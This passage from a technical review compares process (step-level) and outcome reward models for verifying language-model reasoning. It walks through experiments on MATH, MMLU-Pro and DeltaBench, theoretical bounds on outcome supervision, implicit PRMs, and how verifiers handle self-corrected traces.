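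The ORM also seems to have learned to check steps. Trace error covers only problems answered correctly, so the ORM could not have cut it from 11.4% to 4.4% just by avoiding wrong answers. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. When the researchers chose the second generator's training solutions by ORM score instead of by the answer check, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that a verifier can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer.

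### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on PRM800K, their set of human step labels, to make a PRM, and on 100 solutions per problem to make an ORM. The ORM's training set was roughly ten times as large as the PRM's. They tested both on 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem.

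The solutions the PRM chose were correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat the ORM and majority voting at every value of N, and its lead grew with N. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's gain over the ORM at about 8%. If that is a relative gain, the ORM solved about 72% of the problems.

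The researchers also tried exams that appeared after they had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data, with 100 solutions per problem:

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

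The PRM scored highest on every exam. Its nine-point lead over the ORM is partly due to the ORM's weak performance, which was worse than majority voting on all three AP exams (US tests of first-year university material). On the AMC competitions, where the ORM was useful, the PRM led by four points, or three to four problems.

Lightman and colleagues warn that differences in training data complicate this comparison. The PRM was trained mostly on solutions with wrong answers, while the ORM was trained on a random sample.

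### Finer labels and cleaner labels

Step labels differ from final-answer labels in two ways: they locate the mistake, and they mark down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with models that had used about 200 times less pretraining compute. The large PRM took the place of the human annotators. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, then trained three verifiers on the same solutions with different labels:

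1. Step labels from the large PRM.
2. One label per solution from the large PRM.
3. One label per solution from the final-answer check.

The final-answer check would mark the original pens trace correct because it reaches 6 dollars despite the error in step 3. An accurate PRM would mark the whole solution incorrect, or mark steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 incorrect.

If $A$ is the accuracy of best-of-500 selection with each verifier, the total advantage of step labels splits into two parts:

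$$A_{\text{step}} - A_{\text{answer}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{step}} - A_{\text{whole}})}_{\text{finer labels}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{whole}} - A_{\text{answer}})}_{\text{cleaner labels}}$$

Models trained on step labels clearly outperformed those trained on either kind of whole-solution label at every training-set size. Among the whole-solution labels, those from the PRM worked better than those from checking final answers. Cleaner labels therefore helped even though the test counted only final answers. Lightman and colleagues regard the PRM's whole-solution labels as the fairer baseline because they think right answers from bad reasoning are more common on MATH than elsewhere.

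This is the best evidence that the location of a mistake is useful in itself. Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of finding where a failed solution went wrong. On hard problems most solutions fail, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information. If 95% of solutions are wrong, a correct-or-incorrect label carries only 0.29 bits on average. If the first error is equally likely at any of ten steps, its location adds $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, for each wrong solution.

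However, a single model labelled the steps in this experiment, so the labels were probably more consistent than those from many annotators or from rollouts. The advantage may differ in size with labels from those sources.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier tie at DeepMind to the amount of supervision. In their own results, a few step labels gave about the same accuracy as many outcome labels. This is consistent with the DeepMind tie, where the PRM had 1,560 labelled solutions and the ORM had 680,000. Problem difficulty probably mattered too, since right answers with faulty steps are much rarer in grade-school problems than in MATH, so there were fewer wrong outcome labels for step labels to correct.

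Cleaner labels may help less on MATH today. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions to the 500 MATH test problems against reference solutions, and Gemini hardly ever found a right answer with invalid reasoning. A model judge may miss errors that experts would mark, but newer generators probably also make fewer of them.

### Can outcomes teach the value of steps?

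Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes is harder in principle. In their mathematical model, a trace passes through $H$ states, takes an action in each and earns a reward for each action. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total, $R$. A learner with only the totals can still look for step rewards that add up to them:

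$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{traces}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

The learned rewards might be too high early in a trace and too low later, and still add up to the right total. Suppose the data contain two openings that lead to the same state and two endings that start from it. The rewards must add up to the right total for all four combinations, which is possible only if the error is the same for both openings, so it doesn't change which opening is best.

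This argument needs data that cover the relevant states and actions. Suppose one model wrote the training traces and we want to judge another model, $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\text{data}}$ be the probabilities that each model reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s_h,a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

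Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimate from the learned step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, with $n$ traces and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

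$C$ compares single actions, not whole traces. If $\pi$ makes each of ten choices twice as often as the model that generated the data, it can produce a particular trace $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as often, even though $C$ may be only 2. Learning from outcomes therefore doesn't have to become exponentially harder as traces get longer. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

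This conclusion is less secure for language models. The proof relies on different openings leading to the same state, but the state of a written trace is usually all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action, their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. The exponential penalty can then return.

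The extra data still needed can also be large in practice. For a fixed error, $n$ grows with $H^3$ in the bound, so going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies $n$ by 125. This is an upper limit, and the true amount may be lower. But Jia and colleagues rule out only an exponential gap between the two kinds of supervision, so step labels could still have a smaller advantage.

Their theorem also covers only data already collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an exponential gap between outcome and step feedback can exist when a model learns from its own new attempts. The theorem for collected data offers little help with finding the first mistake, because a good estimate of a model's expected total reward doesn't guarantee that any particular step score is right.

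Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards that come from rollouts. They prove that the change in the success rate at each step, called the advantage, is a safe reward for training, while the success rate itself can lead to a worse model. For selection, the advantage has an awkward property. If $Q_i$ is the success rate after step $i$, adding up the changes gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(Q_i - Q_{i-1}) = Q_K - Q_0$$

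All solutions to a problem share the same $Q_0$, so the sum ranks them by their final score alone, just as an ORM would. Scores of this kind can change which solution is selected only if they are aggregated by another rule, such as taking the minimum.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Implicit PRMs put this idea into practice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a language model $\pi_\theta$ on whole-solution labels, using a score that compares it with a fixed reference model:

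$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the whole solution and $\beta$ is a constant. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the score splits into a sum over steps. The score for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the step "25% of 8 is 3" a probability of 0.10 and training lowers it to 0.05. With the paper's value of $\beta = 0.05$, the step scores $0.05 \times \ln 0.5$, or about −0.035.

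Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is a kind of average over all the ways the reference model could continue:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expression $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution. When we average it over the reference model's continuations, everything after step $t$ cancels, so the running total can replace rollouts without generating any text. With a large $\beta$, the running total approaches the average score over continuations, like a soft rollout label, and with a small $\beta$ it approaches the score of the best continuation, like a hard one. Either way it estimates utility, and any errors in the whole-solution score carry over to it.

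The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. For each of the 500 MATH test problems, they then selected from 4, 16 and 64 solutions from three generators, using the lowest step score as the score for each solution.

| Verifier | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, trained with cross-entropy on single solutions | 48.4 |
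| PRM with rollout labels, following *Math-Shepherd* | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, no further training | 45.8 |

The PRM with rollout labels needed 38.8 times as much compute for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version, which did slightly better. Further training on rollout step labels didn't help the best implicit PRM, whose average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that the step labels were noisy and that a better training method might have benefited from them.

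The experiment shows that outcome labels can replace rollout labels, at least for selection. It doesn't show that splitting the score into steps helps, because the researchers didn't train an ordinary ORM on the same data.

Implicit PRMs have also done poorly in other tests. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter EurusPRM models in best-of-8 selection. The models reached 61.6% and 62.0%, the lowest scores of any PRM in the comparison, while majority voting reached 66.2%. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores raised the results to only 62.5% and 63.0%. The models were also bad at locating errors, with an F1 of about 31 on *ProcessBench*.

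### How much of the early advantage remains

Step labels still have an advantage in mathematics when the base model is the same and the labels are clean. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with human step labels, although verifiers that write out their checks beat both step-level and whole-chain classifiers.

The PRM's advantage is much smaller against a strong ORM. The 72-billion-parameter ORM and PRM that nearly tied in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test came from the same model family but were trained on different data. With a larger generator they nearly tied again, at 70.8% for the ORM and 70.7% for the PRM. In best-of-64 selection, the ORM averaged 60.5% across six benchmarks and the PRM 59.2%. Without AIME 2024, however, the PRM leads by 66.3% to 65.3%. AIME has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average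 as each other benchmark, and the ORM selected correct solutions to 11 of them, compared with 7 for the PRM. On the 500 MATH problems, the setting closest to the original experiment, the PRM led by 87.8% to 82.0%.

Step scores can also guide a solution while the generator is writing it. Zhang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to pick the best of eight candidates for each next step. This gave 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for choosing among eight complete solutions with the ORM. Uesato and colleagues had found step-by-step selection slightly worse than choosing among complete solutions.

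A larger N doesn't always favour the PRM, either. *SPRM* (2026) tested older PRMs on CollegeMath, a set of university-level problems. As N rose from 2 to 64, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.0% with *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, and from about 59% to 55.9% and 53.2% with two Llama-based PRMs. Accuracy with majority voting rose from 58.8% to 72.0%. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong solution that a weak PRM scores too highly, so the widening lead that Lightman and colleagues saw depends on having a good PRM.

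Outcome and step labels can also work better together. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to a PRM trained on step labels raised its average best-of-N accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 72.1% to 73.4%. A new method of combining the two kinds of labels reached 74.4%, slightly higher than that of a PRM trained with much more step supervision.

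When the scores are used as training rewards instead, recent experiments also favour checking the reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model whose initial accuracy on the GSM8K test problems was 33.1%. Outcome rewards raised this to 53.8% and process rewards to 63.7%. However, a mixture with 10% process reward reached only 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone, so the benefit did not grow steadily with the share of process reward. *PRIME* (2026) added a check of the reasoning to the final-answer reward and raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.1% to 41.7%. The paper attributes the gain to no longer rewarding lucky guesses, which is a benefit of more accurate labels rather than more detailed ones.

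Using a general reasoning model as the judge may now matter more than the choice of training labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 69.2% in best-of-8 selection and an implicit PRM averaged 68.8%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model with no verifier training, reached 72.8% as a judge. In the same paper, three models trained as judges with outcome rewards alone tended to get better at checking steps as their accuracy on whole solutions improved. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect in their ORM in 2022.

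## Why does the advantage shrink on long traces and outside mathematics?

Most evidence for step labels so far comes from mathematics, with fairly short solutions and, in the best experiments, careful labels. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 14 subject areas, using four kinds of verifier trained under one protocol. The advantage of step labels disappeared, and a verifier that writes out a check of the whole trace clearly performed best. The researchers attribute the lost advantage to long traces, mistakes that are corrected later in the trace, and noisy step labels, but their data support some of these explanations better than others.

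### Four verifiers under one protocol

The four verifiers differ in whether their labels cover steps or whole solutions and in whether they write out their checking. The two classifiers output only scores, and the classifier PRM uses its lowest step score as the score for the trace. The generative ORM writes a check of the trace and ends with "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is correct. The generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it marks wrong, and then gives a "Yes" or "No" for the solution.

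The generative verifiers write $M$ separate checks of each trace (16 in mathematics, 10 elsewhere). If $p_j$ gives the probabilities of the two verdicts at the end of check $j$, the trace's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{p_j(\text{Yes})}{p_j(\text{Yes})+p_j(\text{No})}$$

For mathematics, the researchers trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels. They gave the ORMs unusually clean labels by counting a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

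The questions for the other subjects came from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 fields, including law, history, engineering and mathematics. The traces and step labels came from the *VersaPRM* project. Llama-3.1-8B generated 84,098 training traces, and Llama-3.1-70B, given the correct answer in its prompt, marked the first bad step in each. The ORMs' training labels came from the answer key.

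Training the generative verifiers also required written checks as examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, generated four checks for each training trace, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels, a step called consensus filtering.

### The results in 14 subjects

In mathematics, the classifier PRM outperformed the classifier ORM, and both generative verifiers outperformed both classifiers. The generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

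The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, using 16 traces per question and verifiers built on a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model that wrote the traces | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
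| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The classifier ORM and classifier PRM tied, so step labels neither helped nor hurt. The generative ORM led in every row by two to five points. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is too harsh given these figures. It averaged 57.5% with two traces per question, about a point below the classifier PRM, and matched it with 16.

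The researchers then tested the same verifiers on other benchmarks without retraining them. The generative ORM was also best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative verifiers clearly beat the classifiers. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on traces from SmolLM3-3B and performed about as well as it on traces from Gemma 2.

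The best verifier, the generative ORM, was also over 100 times slower than the classifiers. It took 0.0571 seconds to score one trace, compared with 0.0005 seconds for either classifier and 0.0306 seconds for the generative PRM, which saves time by stopping at the first error.

### Do small errors add up?

The first proposed cause is that false alarms accumulate as traces get longer, as they did in the number triangle. If a verifier independently flags 2% of correct steps and rejects any trace with a flagged step, it passes 82% of correct 10-step traces but only 36% of correct 50-step traces. To pass 82% of the 50-step traces as well, it could flag only 0.4% of correct steps.

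Lee and colleagues asked two PRMs and two ORMs to accept or reject each trace. They grouped the MMLU-Pro traces by length, with one or two steps in the shortest group and 14 to 162 in the longest. As expected, both PRMs fell considerably behind both ORMs as length increased.

Selection only compares traces for the same question, so a penalty on length does no harm if all the candidates are equally long, and it may even help if the wrong ones tend to be longer. The researchers measured how each verifier's gain over majority voting varied with the average trace length in a subject. The correlation was practically zero for the classifier PRM (−0.058), −0.608 for the generative PRM, 0.316 for the classifier ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the generative PRM's result is significant.

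### The theorems and the aggregation rule

Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. If the trace's score is the product of its step scores, the error on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\right)$$

The proof makes three assumptions about the random part of each step's error:

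1. Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least $\sigma^2$.
2. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$.
3. $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, so neighbouring errors cannot cancel each other out completely.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to length. If the errors are independent with a variance of 0.01 per step, a typical score is off by a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and 2 after 50. The generative PRM samples its checks randomly, which adds variance $\tau^2$ per step and changes the bound to $(\sigma^2+\tau^2-2k\rho)T$.

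For an ORM with log-error $\varepsilon$, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \le \tau_{\text{ORM}}^2 + \beta_{\text{ORM}}^2$$

Here $\tau_{\text{ORM}}^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the ORM's error, and $\beta_{\text{ORM}}^2$ is its average squared bias. The result nearly assumes its conclusion, because one of the theorem's premises is that the same variance bound holds at every trace length. Experiments are needed to determine whether long traces make an ORM less reliable.

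The PRM theorems depend heavily on the aggregation rule. The proofs multiply the step scores, but the classifier PRM in the experiments used the minimum, for which

$$\left|\min_t \log\hat u_t - \min_t \log u_t\right| \le \max_t \left|\log\hat u_t - \log u_t\right|$$

The error in the minimum step score is at most the largest error on any single step, so it doesn't have to grow in proportion to the trace's length. The generative PRM doesn't multiply step scores either, since its score is the probability of one final "Yes".

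The choice of rule made little difference. Averaged over the five models in the table, the classifier PRM reached 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step and 64.1% with the mean. The mean and the last step should suffer least from accumulated errors, yet they did worst. Accumulated errors are therefore a poor explanation for the lost advantage in selection, although they are a good explanation of why PRMs reject long correct traces. The best rule may also vary between PRMs, since *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that the last step did marginally better than the product for its own PRM.

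### Everything after the first error

The second proposed cause is a convention in how researchers train PRMs. They usually treat every step after the first error as wrong, or leave those steps out of training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the rule formally by labelling the trace so far instead of the single step. If $e_t$ is 1 when the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 otherwise, then

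$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t$$

Under this convention, once a trace has gone wrong, it counts as wrong from then on. This is reasonable for a short solution in which later steps build on the mistake, but it doesn't account for a trace that later corrects the mistake. In the pens trace, step 4 correctly gives the discount as 2 dollars, but the convention still counts the trace as wrong at that point.

The convention also means that the last label alone shows whether the trace contains an error. Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a PRM only on whole-solution labels, using the highest error probability in the trace as its prediction. The PRM quickly turned into an ORM, giving meaningful scores only at the last step. They fixed this with a weighted average that gives every step some influence.

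To test the effect of the convention, Lee and colleagues took the 15.3% of *ProcessBench* traces that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. They call these "aha" traces, after the moment when a model realises its mistake. Both PRMs accepted them much less often than the ORMs did. Moving from a 1.5-billion to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved the ORMs and made the PRMs worse.

This test is weaker than it looks. The 15.3% are the 521 traces that Zheng and colleagues counted as right answers with a faulty step, and a trace could be included even if no later step identified the mistake. Nearly half of them come from Omni-MATH, where some of the "errors" may be missing justifications. Since all 521 have the right answer, a verifier that accepted everything would score perfectly. The ORMs were also trained on labels that mark any solution with a wrong step as incorrect, so when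 they accept these traces, they miss the errors they were trained to detect. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they were better at finding mistakes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Beyond the First Error*. They compared two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The table shows how often three PRMs accepted the solutions in each set.

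| PRM | Error-free (%) | Self-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 79 | 27 |

The problem with self-correction is therefore real, but its size depends on the PRM. The loss was only 10 points for the PRM trained on labels where rollouts and a judge agreed.

### Do ORMs read the reasoning?

An ORM could also accept "aha" traces by recognising the right answer and ignoring the steps. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced all the steps before the last one with steps from other traces, though they describe this as random shuffling. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, and fell further with the 7-billion-parameter base model.

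The ORMs evidently use the earlier steps. But steps from another trace may be unrelated to the question, and an ORM could detect this without following the argument. Reordering a trace's own steps, or changing one number, would be a harder test of whether the ORM checks the reasoning.

### Noisy labels and missing long traces

The third proposed cause is the quality of the step labels. On MMLU-Pro, the ORMs get almost perfect labels from the answer key, while the PRMs depend on a language model's labels for each step. Lee and colleagues simulated label errors in mathematics by flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. The classifier PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative PRM was more robust.

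They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. With 16 traces per question from Llama-3.1-8B, the better labels raised the classifier PRM's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, slightly above the classifier ORM's 65.4%. The generative ORM was still well ahead, at 70.0%.

Consensus filtering creates a different problem for the generative PRM by discarding most of its checks, especially those of long traces. The researchers kept a check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. If each verdict independently matches with probability 0.95, a check of 10 correct steps survives 60% of the time and a check of 30 only 21%. The generative ORM's checks need only one matching verdict, however long the trace. Overall, 51.1% of the generative ORM's checks survived, compared with 28.0% of the generative PRM's. In engineering, where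 traces are long, the figures were 37.0% and 13.5%.

The generative PRM therefore learned mostly from short traces. The Wasserstein distance between training and test trace lengths, roughly the average amount by which the training lengths would have to change to match the test lengths, was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM's training data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. Across subjects, the generative PRM tended to gain less where the distance was larger (correlation −0.625).

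A correlation can't establish that the mismatch caused the poor results, and an attempt to reduce the mismatch suggests that it was not the main cause. The researchers relaxed the filter so that a check no longer had to place the error at the labelled step. This raised the share of surviving checks to 45.5% and cut the distance by about a third, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The relaxed filter also kept far more training data, so a shortage of examples can't explain much of the gap either.

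### Long traces in DeltaBench

DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests verifiers on much longer traces than *ProcessBench*. Its 1,236 traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, an average of about 16 per trace, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked every section that contained an error.

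A verifier has to find all the wrong sections, and its F1 combines the share of wrong sections it finds with the share of the sections it flags that are actually wrong. The best LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2, ahead of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (28.4) and o1-preview (27.0). Its 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4, so size didn't help. These judges are now old and newer ones would probably do better, but the effect of length is still informative.

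As traces grew from between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 7,000, the judges' scores fell markedly. The PRMs' scores were lower overall but much more stable. He et al. attribute this to the PRMs scoring one section after another while the judges process the whole trace at once. The finding that PRMs suffer most from length comes from a different task, in which the verifier must accept or reject the whole trace. In that task, a false alarm in one section can lead the verifier to reject the whole trace, whereas in finding mistakes it doesn't affect the verdicts on other sections. On longer traces, step scores can therefore work better for finding mistakes, and whole-trace scores for deciding whether to trust the answer.

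DeltaBench also found that, on average, 67.8% of the reflections in its traces, where a model rechecks its work, did not lead to the right answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) similarly found that training on traces with many reflections improves models mainly by making their first attempt more accurate, and doesn't teach them to correct mistakes. Models may therefore recover from mistakes less often than the length of modern traces suggests.

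The pattern of backtracking can also help distinguish correct traces from wrong ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. An early, isolated repair was often compatible with a correct solution, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered near the end. A verifier that treats every abandoned step alike misses this difference.

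### Verifiers built for recovery

The most direct way to handle self-correction is to change the labels. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the mistake ("error propagation") and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach ("error cessation"). Under these rules, step 3 in the pens trace is wrong and step 4 is right.

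An LLM judge applied these rules to 1.7 million examples, which the researchers used to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The PRM reached an F1 of 82.8 for judging single steps of long traces, against 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When selecting from 64 solutions, it solved 81.6% of the 500 MATH test problems, 3.8 points more than the next-best PRM. The researchers scored each solution by its last step. If they had used the lowest step score instead, the pens trace would still have scored low because step 3 is correctly labelled as a mistake.

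Rollout labels get worse on long traces, because a continuation has more chances to repair an error. When the same researchers labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes a partial remedy in which a language model reads each successful continuation, and any that explicitly corrects the step being labelled counts as a failure for that step.

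Other PRMs evaluate more than the current step. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) combines step scores with a score for the whole trajectory. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the verifier the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The verifier then checks whether each step is valid in itself, agrees with earlier steps, is used sensibly by later ones and helps answer the question.

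In their analysis, the verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases when it saw the later steps, down from 37.6% when it didn't. On *ProcessBench*, the 4-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 72.3 after its first stage of training. It scored 56.3 without the later steps and 61.1 without its earlier verdicts. For finished traces, reading the later steps takes only 10% to 16% more tokens. If the verifier has to guide a solution while the generator is still writing, the generator must first complete every candidate step, which adds 72%.

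The researchers attribute much of the improvement to no longer penalising detours that later turn out well, but their training data give some reason to doubt this. PRM800K traces end at the first error, so for the second stage of training a model wrote the rest, and the researchers kept only continuations with a wrong final answer. That stage therefore included no examples of a mistake followed by a successful recovery. The verifier may have learned partly to identify errors from their later consequences, as the PRO method does.

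### Verifiers built for several domains

A PRM trained on mathematics may also do badly elsewhere simply because it lacks the knowledge. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on finding the first error in six fields:

| Field | Errors located (%) | Sound traces passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5 | 71.1 | 55.5 |
| Chemistry | 26.8 | 75.1 | 39.5 |
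| Physics | 24.4 | 71.8 | 36.4 |
| Medicine | 14.0 | 73.2 | 23.5 |
| Biology | 13.2 | 86.1 | 22.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 73.1 | 19.0 |

Outside mathematics, the PRM passed at least as many sound traces as before but missed far more errors. This suggests that accumulated false alarms were not the main problem, since they would have made it reject more sound traces. Adding examples from planning problems to its training data raised its F1 in biology to 29.6 but left its F1 in physics about the same, at 36.2.

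Process reward models can be less accurate on unfamiliar problems even within mathematics. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one on rollout labels for problems with images, leaving out one set of geometry problems. The model's errors were substantially larger on that set than on new problems from a source used in training. It also overestimated the chance of success when a weaker model wrote the continuations.

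*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid relying on specialist knowledge by judging how well each step follows from the one before. The verifier receives only the question, the previous step and the current one. *ContextPRM* used GPT-4o mini to relabel the *VersaPRM* traces under this standard. The first labelled error moved earlier in 42.8% of traces, including 24.7% of those previously labelled error-free.

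On nine MMLU-Pro subjects that don't rely on mathematics, weighting each trace's vote by its *ContextPRM* score beat plain majority voting by 6.5%, compared with 2.2% for *VersaPRM* and 0.5% for PRMs trained on mathematics. Used alone, the new labels and the narrower view each improved on *VersaPRM* by only about half a point. Combining them reduced performance in mathematics by 2.2%.

*ContextPRM* shows that better training can make a PRM useful outside mathematics, but it leaves open two of the problems that Lee and colleagues raised. It still labels every step after the first error as wrong, and it compares its PRM only with other PRMs and majority voting, so an ORM trained on the same traces might do as well.

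### Limits of the comparison

The main weakness of the study by Lee and colleagues is that several things changed between mathematics and the other subjects. Outside mathematics, the traces were different, the step labels came from a language model instead of people, and the ORMs' labels came from an answer key instead of the steps. The tie between the classifiers could be due to the subjects or only to the labels, and the gain from relabelling suggests that the labels are at least part of the reason. Human step labels in law or medicine would help separate these explanations but would be expensive.

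The researchers also trained every verifier with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Full training might have helped some verifiers more than others. When they varied the learning rate and the size of the LoRA component, the classifier PRM scored between 64.0% and 66.0% and the generative PRM's score hardly changed, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the generative ORM's lead. They did not train the verifiers with reinforcement learning or give them tools such as calculators.

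The models are now old. The verifiers started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 or from Qwen3-8B, and most of the traces came from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which don't reason at length by default. A typical MMLU-Pro trace in the study had fewer than 14 steps, so the results are weak evidence about traces with hundreds of steps, where both accumulated errors and successful recoveries should matter more.

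## Which kind of score agrees better with human judges?

No study appears to have directly tested whether a model's step scores or its whole-trace scores agree better with human judgement. People agree with one another more often on whether a trace contains an error than on which step contains it, but this doesn't mean that a model's whole-trace scores are closer to human judgement. A direct test would need people to give the same traces both step labels and an overall grade, so that researchers could compare step-level and whole-trace evaluators with both kinds of human judgement. Existing studies cover parts of the question, but they use different measures of agreement, which can give very different results on the same data.

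### Measures of agreement

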